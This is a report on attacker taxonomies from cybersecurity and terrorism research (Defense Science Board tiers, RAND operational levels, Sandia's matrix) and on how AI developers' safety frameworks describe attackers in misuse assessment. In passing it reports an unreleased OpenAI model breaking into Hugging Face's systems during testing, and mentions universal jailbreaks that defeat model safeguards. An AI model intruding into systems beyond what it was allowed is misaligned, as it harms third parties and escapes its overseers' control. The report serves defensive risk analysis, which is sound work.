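# Attacker taxonomies from cybersecurity, insider-threat and terrorism research, and their use in assessing AI misuse

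## What attacker taxonomies are for and how AI developers describe attackers

An attacker taxonomy sorts possible attackers into types or levels. Security researchers, military advisers and students of terrorism have built many such taxonomies, and most compare attackers on some mix of skill, money, staff, time, access, motive and willingness to take risks. Most exist to protect something, such as a network, a weapons plant or a secret. The companies that build the most capable AI models now describe attackers too, but they do so to judge how much harm people could deliberately do with a model's help. This work is called AI misuse assessment.

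Defenders cannot list everyone who might attack them, because most potential attackers are strangers and some have not yet thought of attacking. They still have to decide how much security they need, and any decision implies a guess about who will attack. A taxonomy puts that guess in writing, where other people can dispute it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, did this for the theft of AI models. It defined five levels of attacking operation, asked experts to estimate how feasible each method of theft was at each level, and set out five graded benchmarks of security measures. A company that uses the scheme can state which attackers it means to keep out, and a government official can ask whether that is enough.

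A *dimension* is a property on which a taxonomy compares attackers (some authors write "attribute" or "axis"). A *level* is one step in a ranking from least to most capable. The divisions between levels are approximate, and RAND describes its own levels as thresholds along a continuum. An *attacker profile* describes one kind of attacker by giving a value on each dimension. In 2024 the AI company Magic published an unusually full profile of a malicious actor who has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, $1 million of computing and three months to work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes this profile in a survey of twelve developers' policies and builds on the survey to propose a taxonomy with six attributes. A profile is one part of a *threat model*, an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps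 and with what means.

Capability and intent should be assessed separately because people often have one without the other. Skill, money, staff, time and access affect what an attacker could do, while motive and willingness to take risks affect whether the attacker would try, and against whom. A university virologist has much of the capability for a biological attack but no wish to carry one out. A violent sect may want to carry one out but have no member who can grow a virus. The word "terrorists", which Zhang found in OpenAI's policy, describes people's intent but doesn't indicate whether they can run a laboratory.

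*Uplift* is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with a model, compared with what the same attacker can achieve without it. Researchers measure it in trials that resemble drug trials. Zhang describes one from March 2026, in which Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices access to several leading models and compared them with novices who had only ordinary internet search. The novices with models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks. This is a large effect, but it applies only to novices doing knowledge tasks. A trial with doctoral students, or one that tested laboratory work, would measure something else, so an uplift figure is hard to use without an attacker profile.

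### Whom the developers describe

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, which consists mainly of commitments to add specified safeguards if a model's capability crosses a specified threshold. The threshold definitions also describe the attackers, usually in half a sentence.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". For novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, the attacker is a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. A model crosses this threshold when it lets such a team do without a type of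 specialist so rare that there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

That wording is recent. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", a phrase that now appears only in the policy's changelog. By April 2026 the example had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as Zhang recorded, and in May Anthropic revised the threshold again. These revisions removed the reference to states and added a budget and a qualification. The new wording is easier to test against, though "millions of dollars" still covers a wide range.

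The same policy also covers much stronger attackers. If a model can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong case that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation extends to insiders, people who use their authorised access to an organisation to cause harm, including the chief executive. Anthropic addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

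OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. The company released this version on 15 April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). For biology and chemistry, High means meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, reproduces the definition of a novice: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A biology graduate could therefore count as a novice, though most people would not use the word that way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for a product the company treated as High, leaves out this qualification and describes the threshold as helping "a novice".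 The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* lists two routes to misuse that OpenAI noted for that product, one through beginners and one through experts whose work it could make easier.

When OpenAI assesses cyberattack risk, it mostly describes the model rather than the attacker. Its *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it did so because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers only to "malicious actors" who face lower barriers to entry. Zhang found that the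 *Preparedness Framework* mentions "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" elsewhere, but gives no details about them.

There is a case for leaving the attacker unspecified, since the user's skill matters less if the model does the skilled work. But someone still has to supply "the right tools and access", and an attacker who has them differs a good deal from one who does not, so the condition amounts to an unstated attacker profile.

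OpenAI's text may change, since the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, and the incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. A profile of a human attacker would not have helped in that incident, because nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts its evaluations by High and Critical.

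Google DeepMind describes attackers mainly by their resources. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), as quoted by Zhang, refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks. Such labels are common across the industry, and Zhang complains that developers rarely explain what separates one tier from the next.

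The table compares the three companies' wording with the usual dimensions. Its Google DeepMind rows rest on Zhang's quotations.

| Threshold | Attacker | Dimensions given | Dimensions left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Skill; staff, loosely ("relatively small teams") | Money, time, equipment, motive |
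| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "Well-resourced team" | Money, skill; staff, loosely | Time, equipment, motive |
| Anthropic, automated research | Any users, with or without state backing; insiders | Backing, access | Skill, time, motive |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Novice" | Skill | Money, staff, time, equipment, motive |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | None | All |
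| Google DeepMind, CBRN | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Resources, without figures | Skill, staff, time, motive |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "Well-resourced state actors" | Resources, state backing | Skill, staff, time, motive |

None of the three gives the attacker a time limit. This matters when designing a test, because evaluators often let a model attempt a task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better represent what an attacker could sustain. The answer depends on the attacker's time and money, and it can change the result, since a model can fail a task in five attempts but solve it within a hundred.

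Motive is also missing, beyond a general assumption of ill will. This omission is easier to defend, because a threshold concerns what harm a model makes possible, and a company can reasonably assume that somebody wants to cause the harm. But that assumption is not enough to estimate how likely the harm is, because likelihood depends on how many such people there are and what they would risk.

The frameworks also differ over what "without the model" means. OpenAI compares its novice with a person who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the 2023 models would have helped an attacker, the same model gives that attacker more uplift when measured against the 2021 baseline than against the 2023 one.

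### A model to steal and a model to use

RAND's levels cover attackers who try to steal, copy or mimic a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. The study leaves misuse of legitimate access outside its scope. RAND's attacker is after the model itself, whereas the attacker in a misuse assessment may be a paying customer who uses the model against another target, such as a hospital network or the population of a city.

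The people who could steal a model and the people who would gain most from misusing it are often different. Zhang quotes Google DeepMind's judgment that the low to medium resourced actors who would probably gain the most CBRN uplift are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the middle one of RAND's five levels. Exfiltration here means stealing the model's weights. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. According to the changelog in its policy, the chemical and biological threat models behind that standard involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic judged that a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on requests of all kinds, was more likely than theft to lead to such use, and that the few employees capable of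 stealing the model did not change the risk much.

So the two purposes require looking at different parts of the ranking. Someone who protects a target starts with the strongest attacker the defences must withstand, and expects those defences to stop most weaker attackers as well. Someone who assesses misuse needs to know how much a model would increase each attacker's capability, which a ranking by strength does not show. A state laboratory with its own specialists may be the most dangerous attacker on the list and still gain little from a model, while a small group with a science degree between them gains a lot. The weakest attackers are not always the right ones to focus on either, since Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with money and doctorates that lacks one rare kind of expertise.

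Theft can lead to misuse, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND put the cost of doing so at under a cent per word. Anthropic's recommendations accordingly cover harm "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights" in a single sentence. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, theft no longer matters, but misuse matters more because the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. Zhang therefore wants open-weight developers in particular to write down who their attackers might be before release. In the April survey, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not done so.

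### Three questions for each dimension

A dimension *carries over* if it stays meaningful, and an assessor can still estimate it, when the work changes from protecting a target to assessing misuse. Three questions help to settle that:

1. Does the dimension mean the same when the model is the tool and not the target?
2. Does the attacker's value on it stay fixed once the attacker has the model?
3. Can an assessor estimate it before release?

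Access, as a dimension of an attacker profile, means different things for different attackers. For the intruder RAND describes, it means a way into the AI company's systems. For a person who misuses a model, it could mean an account, a jailbreak or a downloaded copy, and that person may also need access to a laboratory or to the network under attack. A profile that says "high access" without saying access to what is useless for assessing misuse, even if it works for assessing break-ins at AI companies.

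An AI model can change an attacker's effective skill, which defenders in ordinary security work usually treat as fixed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons exists because of this possibility and concerns models that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise". With such a model, a team with no leading specialist may perform like a team that recruited one. Assessors of AI misuse can still use a dimension such as skill, but they have to record one value with the model and one without. The difference is part of the uplift.

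Estimation before release is hard because the evidence usually comes afterwards. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, draws on real incidents, and Zhang considers such catalogues poorly suited to people who have not yet acted. Assessors can get earlier evidence on some dimensions by experiment, for example by recruiting biology graduates, giving them a budget and a deadline, and seeing what they manage. But they cannot give participants a sincere wish to kill, and no company can recruit for some attacker profiles. In February 2026, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Better tests might have reduced this uncertainty, but they would have had to use stand-ins for the attacker.

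## Ranking attackers in levels: the Defense Science Board tiers and RAND operational capacity

The simplest taxonomies put all attackers in one order, from least to most capable. The Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, sorted cyberattackers into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). RAND's 2024 scheme ranks attackers who might steal AI models and has five levels. Both schemes combine several dimensions into one scale, so attackers who are strong on one dimension and weak on another are hard to place.

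### Six tiers of cyberattacker

The Defense Science Board divided attackers by how they obtain vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let an intruder do something the owner did not intend. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit publicly known flaws. Those in Tiers III and IV can discover unreported flaws. Those in Tiers V and VI have the money and time to create flaws, for instance by altering a chip before it reaches the customer, which gets them into otherwise well-protected systems.

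| Tier | Attackers | Vulnerabilities | The board's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who run other people's code | Known | Phishing: malicious email from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced people who can write their own tools | Known | Spear-phishing: malicious email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Skilled intruders who steal data to sell to other criminals | New | None |
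| IV | Organised, well-funded professional teams, criminal or state | New | Flame, a complex computer virus |
| V | States that tamper with products during design, manufacture or supply | Created | Altered hardware (Tiers V and VI together) |
| VI | States that combine cyberattack with all their other military and intelligence means, at scale | Created | Soviet implants in typewriters |

Each of the three classes contains two tiers, and what separates them differs by class. Tier II differs from Tier I in the ability to write code. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in the size and organisation of the team. Tier VI differs from Tier V in its use of spies, bribery and blackmail, and in how many operations the state can run at once. The board was not quite consistent about where the lowest class ends. Its table puts people who write their own tools for known flaws in Tier II, but the paragraph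 that introduces the three classes mentions them together with people who discover new flaws.

The board also described attackers' motives. It thought that Tier I attackers wanted to brag about an attack as much as to do damage, and that Tier II attackers went after something specific, such as financial data. But motive doesn't affect the ranking, which is based on skill and resources, so a committed saboteur who only knew how to run downloaded tools would still belong in Tier I.

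The board drew the tiers as a pyramid because a vast number of people can operate at Tiers I and II, but only a few states, of which it named the United States, China and Russia, can operate at Tiers V and VI. It also gave each tier a dollar figure for the nominal investment an attacker needs to operate there. At the time, ready-made attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the owner had not fixed. The board described Tiers V and VI as requiring billions of dollars and years of work.

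The typewriter case shows what attackers can do with the extra money. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters with Soviet implants reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. A bar inside each machine looked normal but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post nearby. According to the Defense Science Board, Soviet officers used their control of customs checkpoints to insert the devices. The Americans expected microphones, because the Soviets had always favoured them, and learned of the implants only when a friendly intelligence service warned them. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers, working six days a week, needed X-rays to find the modification. They initially disagreed over whether the odd circuit was Soviet or a memory feature that IBM had added.

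Much of this took highly skilled engineering, but a private team with equally good engineers would still have lacked the customs post. The board also described the case as "then" high-tier, and noted that by 2013 criminals were routinely fitting altered card readers to cash machines. The tiers therefore depend on the date, because criminals can later use a cruder form of a method that once indicated a superpower.

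### Three caveats and an assumption about deterrence

The Defense Science Board warned that attackers in the higher tiers use the lowest-level method that will achieve their aim. This saves effort, hides them among ordinary attacks and keeps their best techniques secret. An investigator who finds a phishing email therefore learns only the minimum that the sender can do, and incident records will tend to undercount attackers in the higher tiers.

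States may also use non-state groups as proxies, which gives a middle-tier group access to higher-tier capability. The board thought this especially likely in countries that do not separate the state from commercial life. This is the closest thing in the 2013 scheme to uplift from an AI model, since in both cases a group gains capability it did not build. But a state chooses its proxies and may suffer if they go too far, whereas an AI company sells to many customers it knows little about.

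The board conceded that Tier VI methods could penetrate almost any target, given enough time, but at great expense. A Tier VI state differs from a Tier V one in having the money, people and equipment to run many such operations at once, so a single brilliant operation is not enough to place a state in Tier VI.

The board recommended a different strategy for each pair of tiers. Good ordinary defence can deal with Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, defenders also need measures such as planning for the consequences of a successful attack. Nobody can fully defend against Tiers V and VI, so the United States has to deter them. The board believed that deterrence would work because only a few states had reached those tiers and each had much to lose. It said that terrorist organisations and lone attackers would not be deterred, but it discussed them as low- and mid-tier threats, which better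 defences could address.

This strategy works only if the attackers whom nobody can deter stay in the lower tiers. The ranking can't show whether they will, because it leaves out what an attacker would risk. If some tool gave a terrorist group Tier V capabilities, someone following the board's scheme would rank the group correctly but then try to deter it, which the board expected to fail against such a group.

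The tiers also do not measure harm. The Pentagon's own test attackers, working in small teams for short periods, used low-tier methods with tools from the internet and disrupted military exercises so badly that organisers typically had to restart them without the cyberattack. A low-tier attack on a badly defended power company could also do serious harm. Later users have still read the tiers as a scale of severity. The CyberWire's *The global threat landscape*, a trade-press account of a conference panel, describes them as running from "nuisances" to "existential threats".

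### RAND's five levels of operation

RAND ranks operations rather than attackers. It simplifies differences in attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single scale called operational capacity (OC). Each level is defined to include the capacities of the levels below it. Each has a title, such as "Amateur attempts" for OC1, but the title is only an intuitive example, and the definition takes precedence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

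An OC1 operation is roughly what one person with limited professional expertise in information security could do in several days with up to $1,000, starting with no infrastructure and no access to the target. OC2 corresponds to one broadly capable person with several weeks, $10,000 and some personal infrastructure for cyberattacks. OC3 corresponds to ten experienced professionals working for several months with $1 million and major infrastructure, and it also includes insiders.

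At OC4, a hundred people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations, spend a year and up to $10 million. They have vast infrastructure and can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC5 involves a thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. They have years to work and up to $1 billion, along with infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades.

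Ranking operations accounts for the board's warning that strong attackers use weak methods. A capable hacker group that runs an untargeted campaign counts as OC2, and an experienced hacker who attacks completely at random counts as OC1. The same state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations in a year and a handful at OC5.

The dollar figures in the two schemes are also not directly comparable. The board's are the cost of building the capability to join a tier, while RAND's are the budget for a single operation.

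### How unequal the steps are

RAND's definitions allow a rough calculation of the labour at each level. The table uses assumed values of four for "several" and three for "years", with five working days in a week, 21 in a month and 250 in a year. The results are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

| Level | People | Time | Maximum budget | Person-days | Multiple of the level below | Budget per person-day |
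|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 4 | – | $250 |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 20 | 5 | $500 |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 840 | 42 | $1,200 |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | 25,000 | 30 | $400 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 750,000 | 30 | $1,300 |

From the lowest level to the highest, labour grows by a factor of nearly 190,000 and money by a factor of a million. The step from OC1 to OC2 is by far the smallest, because both involve only one person. The step from OC2 to OC3 is about eight times as large. Other readings of "several" change the numbers but hardly change the pattern. If OC3 operations last three to nine months, they take about 600 to 1,900 person-days, still far above OC2 and far below OC4.

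The last column dips at OC4. A budget of $10 million for a hundred people over a year comes to $100,000 each, compared with about $300,000 each per year for OC3. Experienced professionals with vast infrastructure appear to cost a third as much as a criminal gang, probably because the state has already paid for most of what they use. RAND makes this point when it criticises estimating an attack's feasibility from its price. States develop attack methods and reuse them, so one more operation costs them far less than the whole programme did. RAND's budgets may therefore cover almost the full cost of an attack at the bottom of the scale and only part of it higher up.

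RAND also cites national spending figures that help show how rare OC5 operations must be. North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or $400 million to $800 million. That would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the maximum OC4 budget, but not for one at the maximum OC5 budget. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, enough for three operations at the maximum OC5 budget.

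Person-days leave out a good deal, since a thousand ordinary programmers are not an OC5 team. But even for labour alone, the levels are too unevenly spaced to measure uplift. If a tool made attackers ten times as productive, a 50-person-day operation in OC3 would be equivalent to 500 person-days and would still fall in OC3. Yet doubling an operation from 20 person-days to 40 would move it from the top of OC2 into OC3.

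### How RAND's experts scored the attacks

The levels describe attackers' resources, but a company that wants to protect its models also needs to know what those resources make possible. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights. The nine categories of vectors range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, suppliers and forced entry. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said there were real cases unknown to the public.

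RAND then estimated how feasible each vector was at each level, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). That makes 190 scores, and their meaning depends on a few rules:

- The victim is an average technology company with only the security that any such company can easily get. If the vector is a way round a particular defence, the company has that defence.
- An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remain.
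- The score is for a single operation.
- It reflects whichever attacker within the level is best at that kind of attack.
- It combines three things: whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk.

RAND's scores apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that the aggregate likelihood of success is higher when many attempts are likely. If one operation had a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low score at OC4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a low overall risk for a company that several states want to steal from.

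The rule about willingness causes the most trouble when the scores are reused to assess AI misuse. A low score for forced entry could mean that the attackers lack the people to do it, or that they have the people but don't want to go to prison. The reason hardly matters to a company deciding how thick to make its doors, but an assessor studying a terrorist group cannot reuse a score that assumes a thief's caution. The experts gave one number for ability and willingness together, so nobody can separate the two afterwards.

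RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including national security officials, security staff from AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. After an initial round of estimates, RAND showed the experts tentative scores, asked what they would change, and later held workshops where they could argue with one another. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought wrong. RAND rejected claims directly contradicted by existing evidence. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final score is a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of opinion rather than an arithmetic mean.

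This is a sensible way to use busy people's time, but a score may stand because nobody objected to it, and the tentative figures may have anchored people's opinions.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary digital attacks than about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. This is probably partly because there is less public evidence about advanced operations. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND warns that estimates based only on known cases would be too low, so errors at the upper levels may not cancel out.

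Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 at OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 at OC4 or OC5. On these eight, RAND's experts judged states to differ in kind from all other attackers, so a larger budget or a few more recruits would not have given an OC3 group any of them.

RAND used the scores to assign defences to five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which describes a system that can resist operations at the matching OC level. It generally put a defence in the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1, then adjusted the lists with the experts. SL1 relies largely on standard commercial products. At SL2 a company applies best practice everywhere and keeps the weights on monitored servers. SL3 sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, and requires designers to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access. SL4 isolates the storage and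 uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. The board had reached a similar view of attackers in its Tiers V and VI, but it could rely on the threat of retaliation, which an AI company cannot.

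### Crime syndicates and insiders on one level

RAND's OC3 level includes world-renowned criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The employees have far less money and technical skill than the others, but they may already have access to sensitive resources, as a senior researcher would. RAND put insiders and outside groups in the same level because defending against either requires about the same investment from a company. The measures overlap only partly, so the SL3 benchmark includes both sets.

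So the level depends on the defender's costs, although RAND presents the scale as one of attackers' resources and capabilities. With insiders in OC3, the rule that each level includes the capacities of the levels below holds for the level as a whole but not for each member. Some members can do what an OC2 hacker does, but a disgruntled manager who has never written code cannot.

The scoring rules make this worse. Each score reflects the best attacker in the level for that vector, so the OC3 scores for abusing authorised access presumably reflect an employee, and those for finding new software flaws a crime syndicate. Together, the scores describe an attacker with a senior researcher's access and a professional gang's skills. A gang that bribed a researcher would come close to this, and RAND lists bribery as a vector. A company that prepares for that combination will be safer, but the scores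 do not describe a typical OC3 attacker.

The grouping can also mislead a company that stops at SL2. RAND notes that insiders fall outside the threat model at that level, although they are one of the biggest risks there. The company is exposed to any unhappy employee with the right password as well as to syndicates with a million dollars to spend, but someone who saw only the ranking might think of only the syndicates.

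The reason for grouping these attackers, that they cost similar amounts to defend against, does not apply to AI misuse assessment. Those costs concern the AI company's own systems and have no bearing on an attack on a hospital or a city. A disgruntled researcher, a ransomware gang and a terrorist organisation would want a model's help with different tasks and would start from different abilities. "OC3 attacker" is therefore too broad a label for an uplift estimate, and even its insider category covers people whom insider-threat researchers would divide much further.

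### From model weights to ideas

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, applied the same five levels to a different target: algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A company can lock up a file of weights on a few servers, but insights exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' heads, and some fit into a few sentences. The extension is a useful test of the ranking because it changes what is being protected but keeps the levels the same.

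Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The researchers identified 44 attack vectors and describe 38 as inherited and six as new. The new ones mostly concern people and surveillance, such as former employees and conversations in which someone coaxes out a secret. The inherited 38 differ slightly from the 38 on the 2024 list. Large-scale access to unknown software flaws is missing, and seduction is now a separate entry. Differences between the two studies' overall results could therefore come partly from the changes to the list.

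The scores also come from a different procedure, which affects what they mean. The 2026 experts judged feasibility on a binary scale, and the researchers aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A middling score might therefore mean that half the experts thought an attack feasible and half did not, whereas in the 2024 study it was supposed to mean a middling chance of success. The 2026 report describes its methodology as the earlier one with adaptations.

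The experts thought attackers at every level, including OC1, could feasibly use several vectors, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, deception of staff, and compromised software from outside suppliers. The researchers attribute this to human and procedural failures by the defender, which even an unsophisticated attacker can use. For these vectors, a company learns little from the attacker's level and would learn more by checking its own settings. But the experts thought OC1 and OC2 attackers were much less able to compromise hardware suppliers, because that takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence.

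Experts again disagreed about the upper levels. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. Both groups agreed on the basic measures for the two lowest levels. Estimates for OC4 and OC5 seem to depend a good deal on which experts the researchers invite.

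An AI company that overestimates its attackers by one level could drive away the researchers whose ideas it wants to protect, because the highest security levels are so restrictive. For the most sensitive insights, the fifth level includes travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work.

The extension also shows that RAND's OC levels measure an attacker's capacity to obtain something, but not the capacity to use it. A thief with a model's weights can simply run the model, but one with a training method needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the value of a stolen insight depends heavily on what the recipient can already do. The gap between obtaining and using can be even wider in AI misuse, since obtaining a model may take only a subscription.

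### One order, many mixtures

When RAND wrote its report, general cybersecurity frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own needs. RAND returned to levels so that companies and outsiders would share one idea of a serious attacker, and a single ranking works well for that purpose. The security levels are cumulative, so a company that meets SL3 also meets SL2. The drawback is that one number represents very different mixtures of skill, money, staff and time.

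Magic's attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with $1 million of computing and three months to work, does not fit neatly into any one level. The staffing and skill are around OC1 or OC2, while the money is at the top of OC3 and the time is roughly there too. The labour comes to about 63 person-days, three times the OC2 figure and less than a tenth of the OC3 figure. RAND tells readers with unusual cases to choose the level that fits best and adjust their security where the case differs. A defender who chose OC3 here would be reasonably safe, but an assessor of misuse would lose the most useful part of the profile, which is that this attacker has plenty of computing power but lacks experienced colleagues. A model might well make up for that lack.

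The two schemes differ in how well they classify attackers once a model does the skilled work. The Defense Science Board defined Tier I by dependence on other people's code and plans, and Tier III by the discovery of new flaws. Suppose a beginner uses a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws, like the one OpenAI rated Critical. Relying on the model for all the code and the plan points to Tier I, but attacking through new flaws points to Tier III or higher. The definitions don't resolve this conflict, because in 2013 the board could reasonably assume that anyone who attacked through undiscovered flaws was able to find them.

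Attackers could already buy unknown flaws, so one with enough money could reach the board's middle class without the skill that defines it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single flaw, depending on the platform. The cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's whole budget, and the most expensive costs more than twice what an OC3 operation can spend.

RAND's definitions work better here. An operation belongs to OC3 if it is roughly comparable to what a team of ten experienced information security professionals could do in several months, and this comparison still makes sense if one person and a model do the work. But it is of little use outside cyberattack and the theft of secrets. It doesn't specify how many trained biologists, or what kind of laboratory, would make a biological attack comparable to OC3.

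Neither ranking is designed to show how many attackers would move up a level with help from an AI model. The board's pyramid does narrow towards the top, while RAND gives only a rough frequency for OC4 and OC5 operations. As an invented example, suppose a million people can mount OC1 operations and a hundred groups can mount OC3 operations. If a model raised one in a thousand of those people to OC3, there would be eleven times as many OC3 attackers as before, even though the definitions of the levels and the strongest attacker on the list would not have changed.

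## Scoring attackers attribute by attribute: the Sandia, Intel, MITRE and STIX schemes

RAND and the Defense Science Board put attackers on one scale. An analyst can instead score each dimension separately, which shows where an attacker scores high and where low. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, scores attackers on seven dimensions. It then keeps only eight of the several thousand possible combinations and ranks them, which brings back much of the awkwardness of a single scale.

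Intel's scheme, MITRE's scheme and STIX, a format for sharing information about attacks, differ in which combinations of attacker attributes they allow. This matters for AI misuse because a model could give an attacker an unusual combination, such as expert advice without expert colleagues.

### Sandia's seven dimensions

US intelligence agencies may know what a dangerous group can do but be unable to tell a power company, because the details are secret. Duggan and colleagues proposed that an agency match the group to a generic profile and give the company only the profile's number. The company could then work out which attacks such a group could carry out, and plan its defences, without learning who the group was. Duggan and colleagues also thought that leaving out names would help people avoid assumptions they had picked up from the press about well-known groups.

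They also left out motives and goals. Three of their dimensions describe the attacker's commitment:

- *Intensity* is how much the attacker will risk. A high-intensity attacker accepts any consequence, including the deaths of members or bystanders. A medium one may accept prison but usually not deaths, and a low one accepts neither.
- *Stealth* is the ability to keep goals, structure and operations secret (low, medium or high).
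- *Time* is how long the attacker can spend preparing, in four steps from "days to weeks" up to "years to decades".

The other four describe resources:

- *Technical personnel* are the members who build and deploy the weapons. The four steps are "ones", "tens", "tens of tens" (several small groups with limited contact between them) and "hundreds".
- *Cyber knowledge* and *kinetic knowledge* cover computers and physical systems respectively (low, medium or high).
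- *Access* is the ability to get a member inside a restricted system, physically or by computer (low, medium or high).

Duggan and colleagues describe commitment as willingness, but only intensity really measures that. Their definition of stealth concerns ability.

In the resulting matrix, Level 1 is the most capable attacker and Level 8 the least, the reverse of RAND's numbering. H, M and L stand for high, medium and low.

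| Level | Technical personnel | Time | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access | Intensity | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds | Years to decades | H | H | H | H | H |
| 2 | Tens of tens | Years to decades | M | H | M | H | H |
| 3 | Tens of tens | Months to years | H | M | M | H | H |
| 4 | Tens | Weeks to months | H | M | M | M | H |
| 5 | Tens | Weeks to months | M | M | M | H | M |
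| 6 | Ones | Weeks to months | M | M | L | M | M |
| 7 | Tens | Months to years | L | L | L | M | M |
| 8 | Ones | Days to weeks | L | L | L | L | L |

Unlike RAND's levels, these are not cumulative. A Level 3 attacker knows more about computers than a higher-ranked Level 2 attacker, and a Level 5 attacker will risk more than a Level 4 attacker. Level 7 has more people and time than Level 6 but ranks below it, apparently because its people know less.

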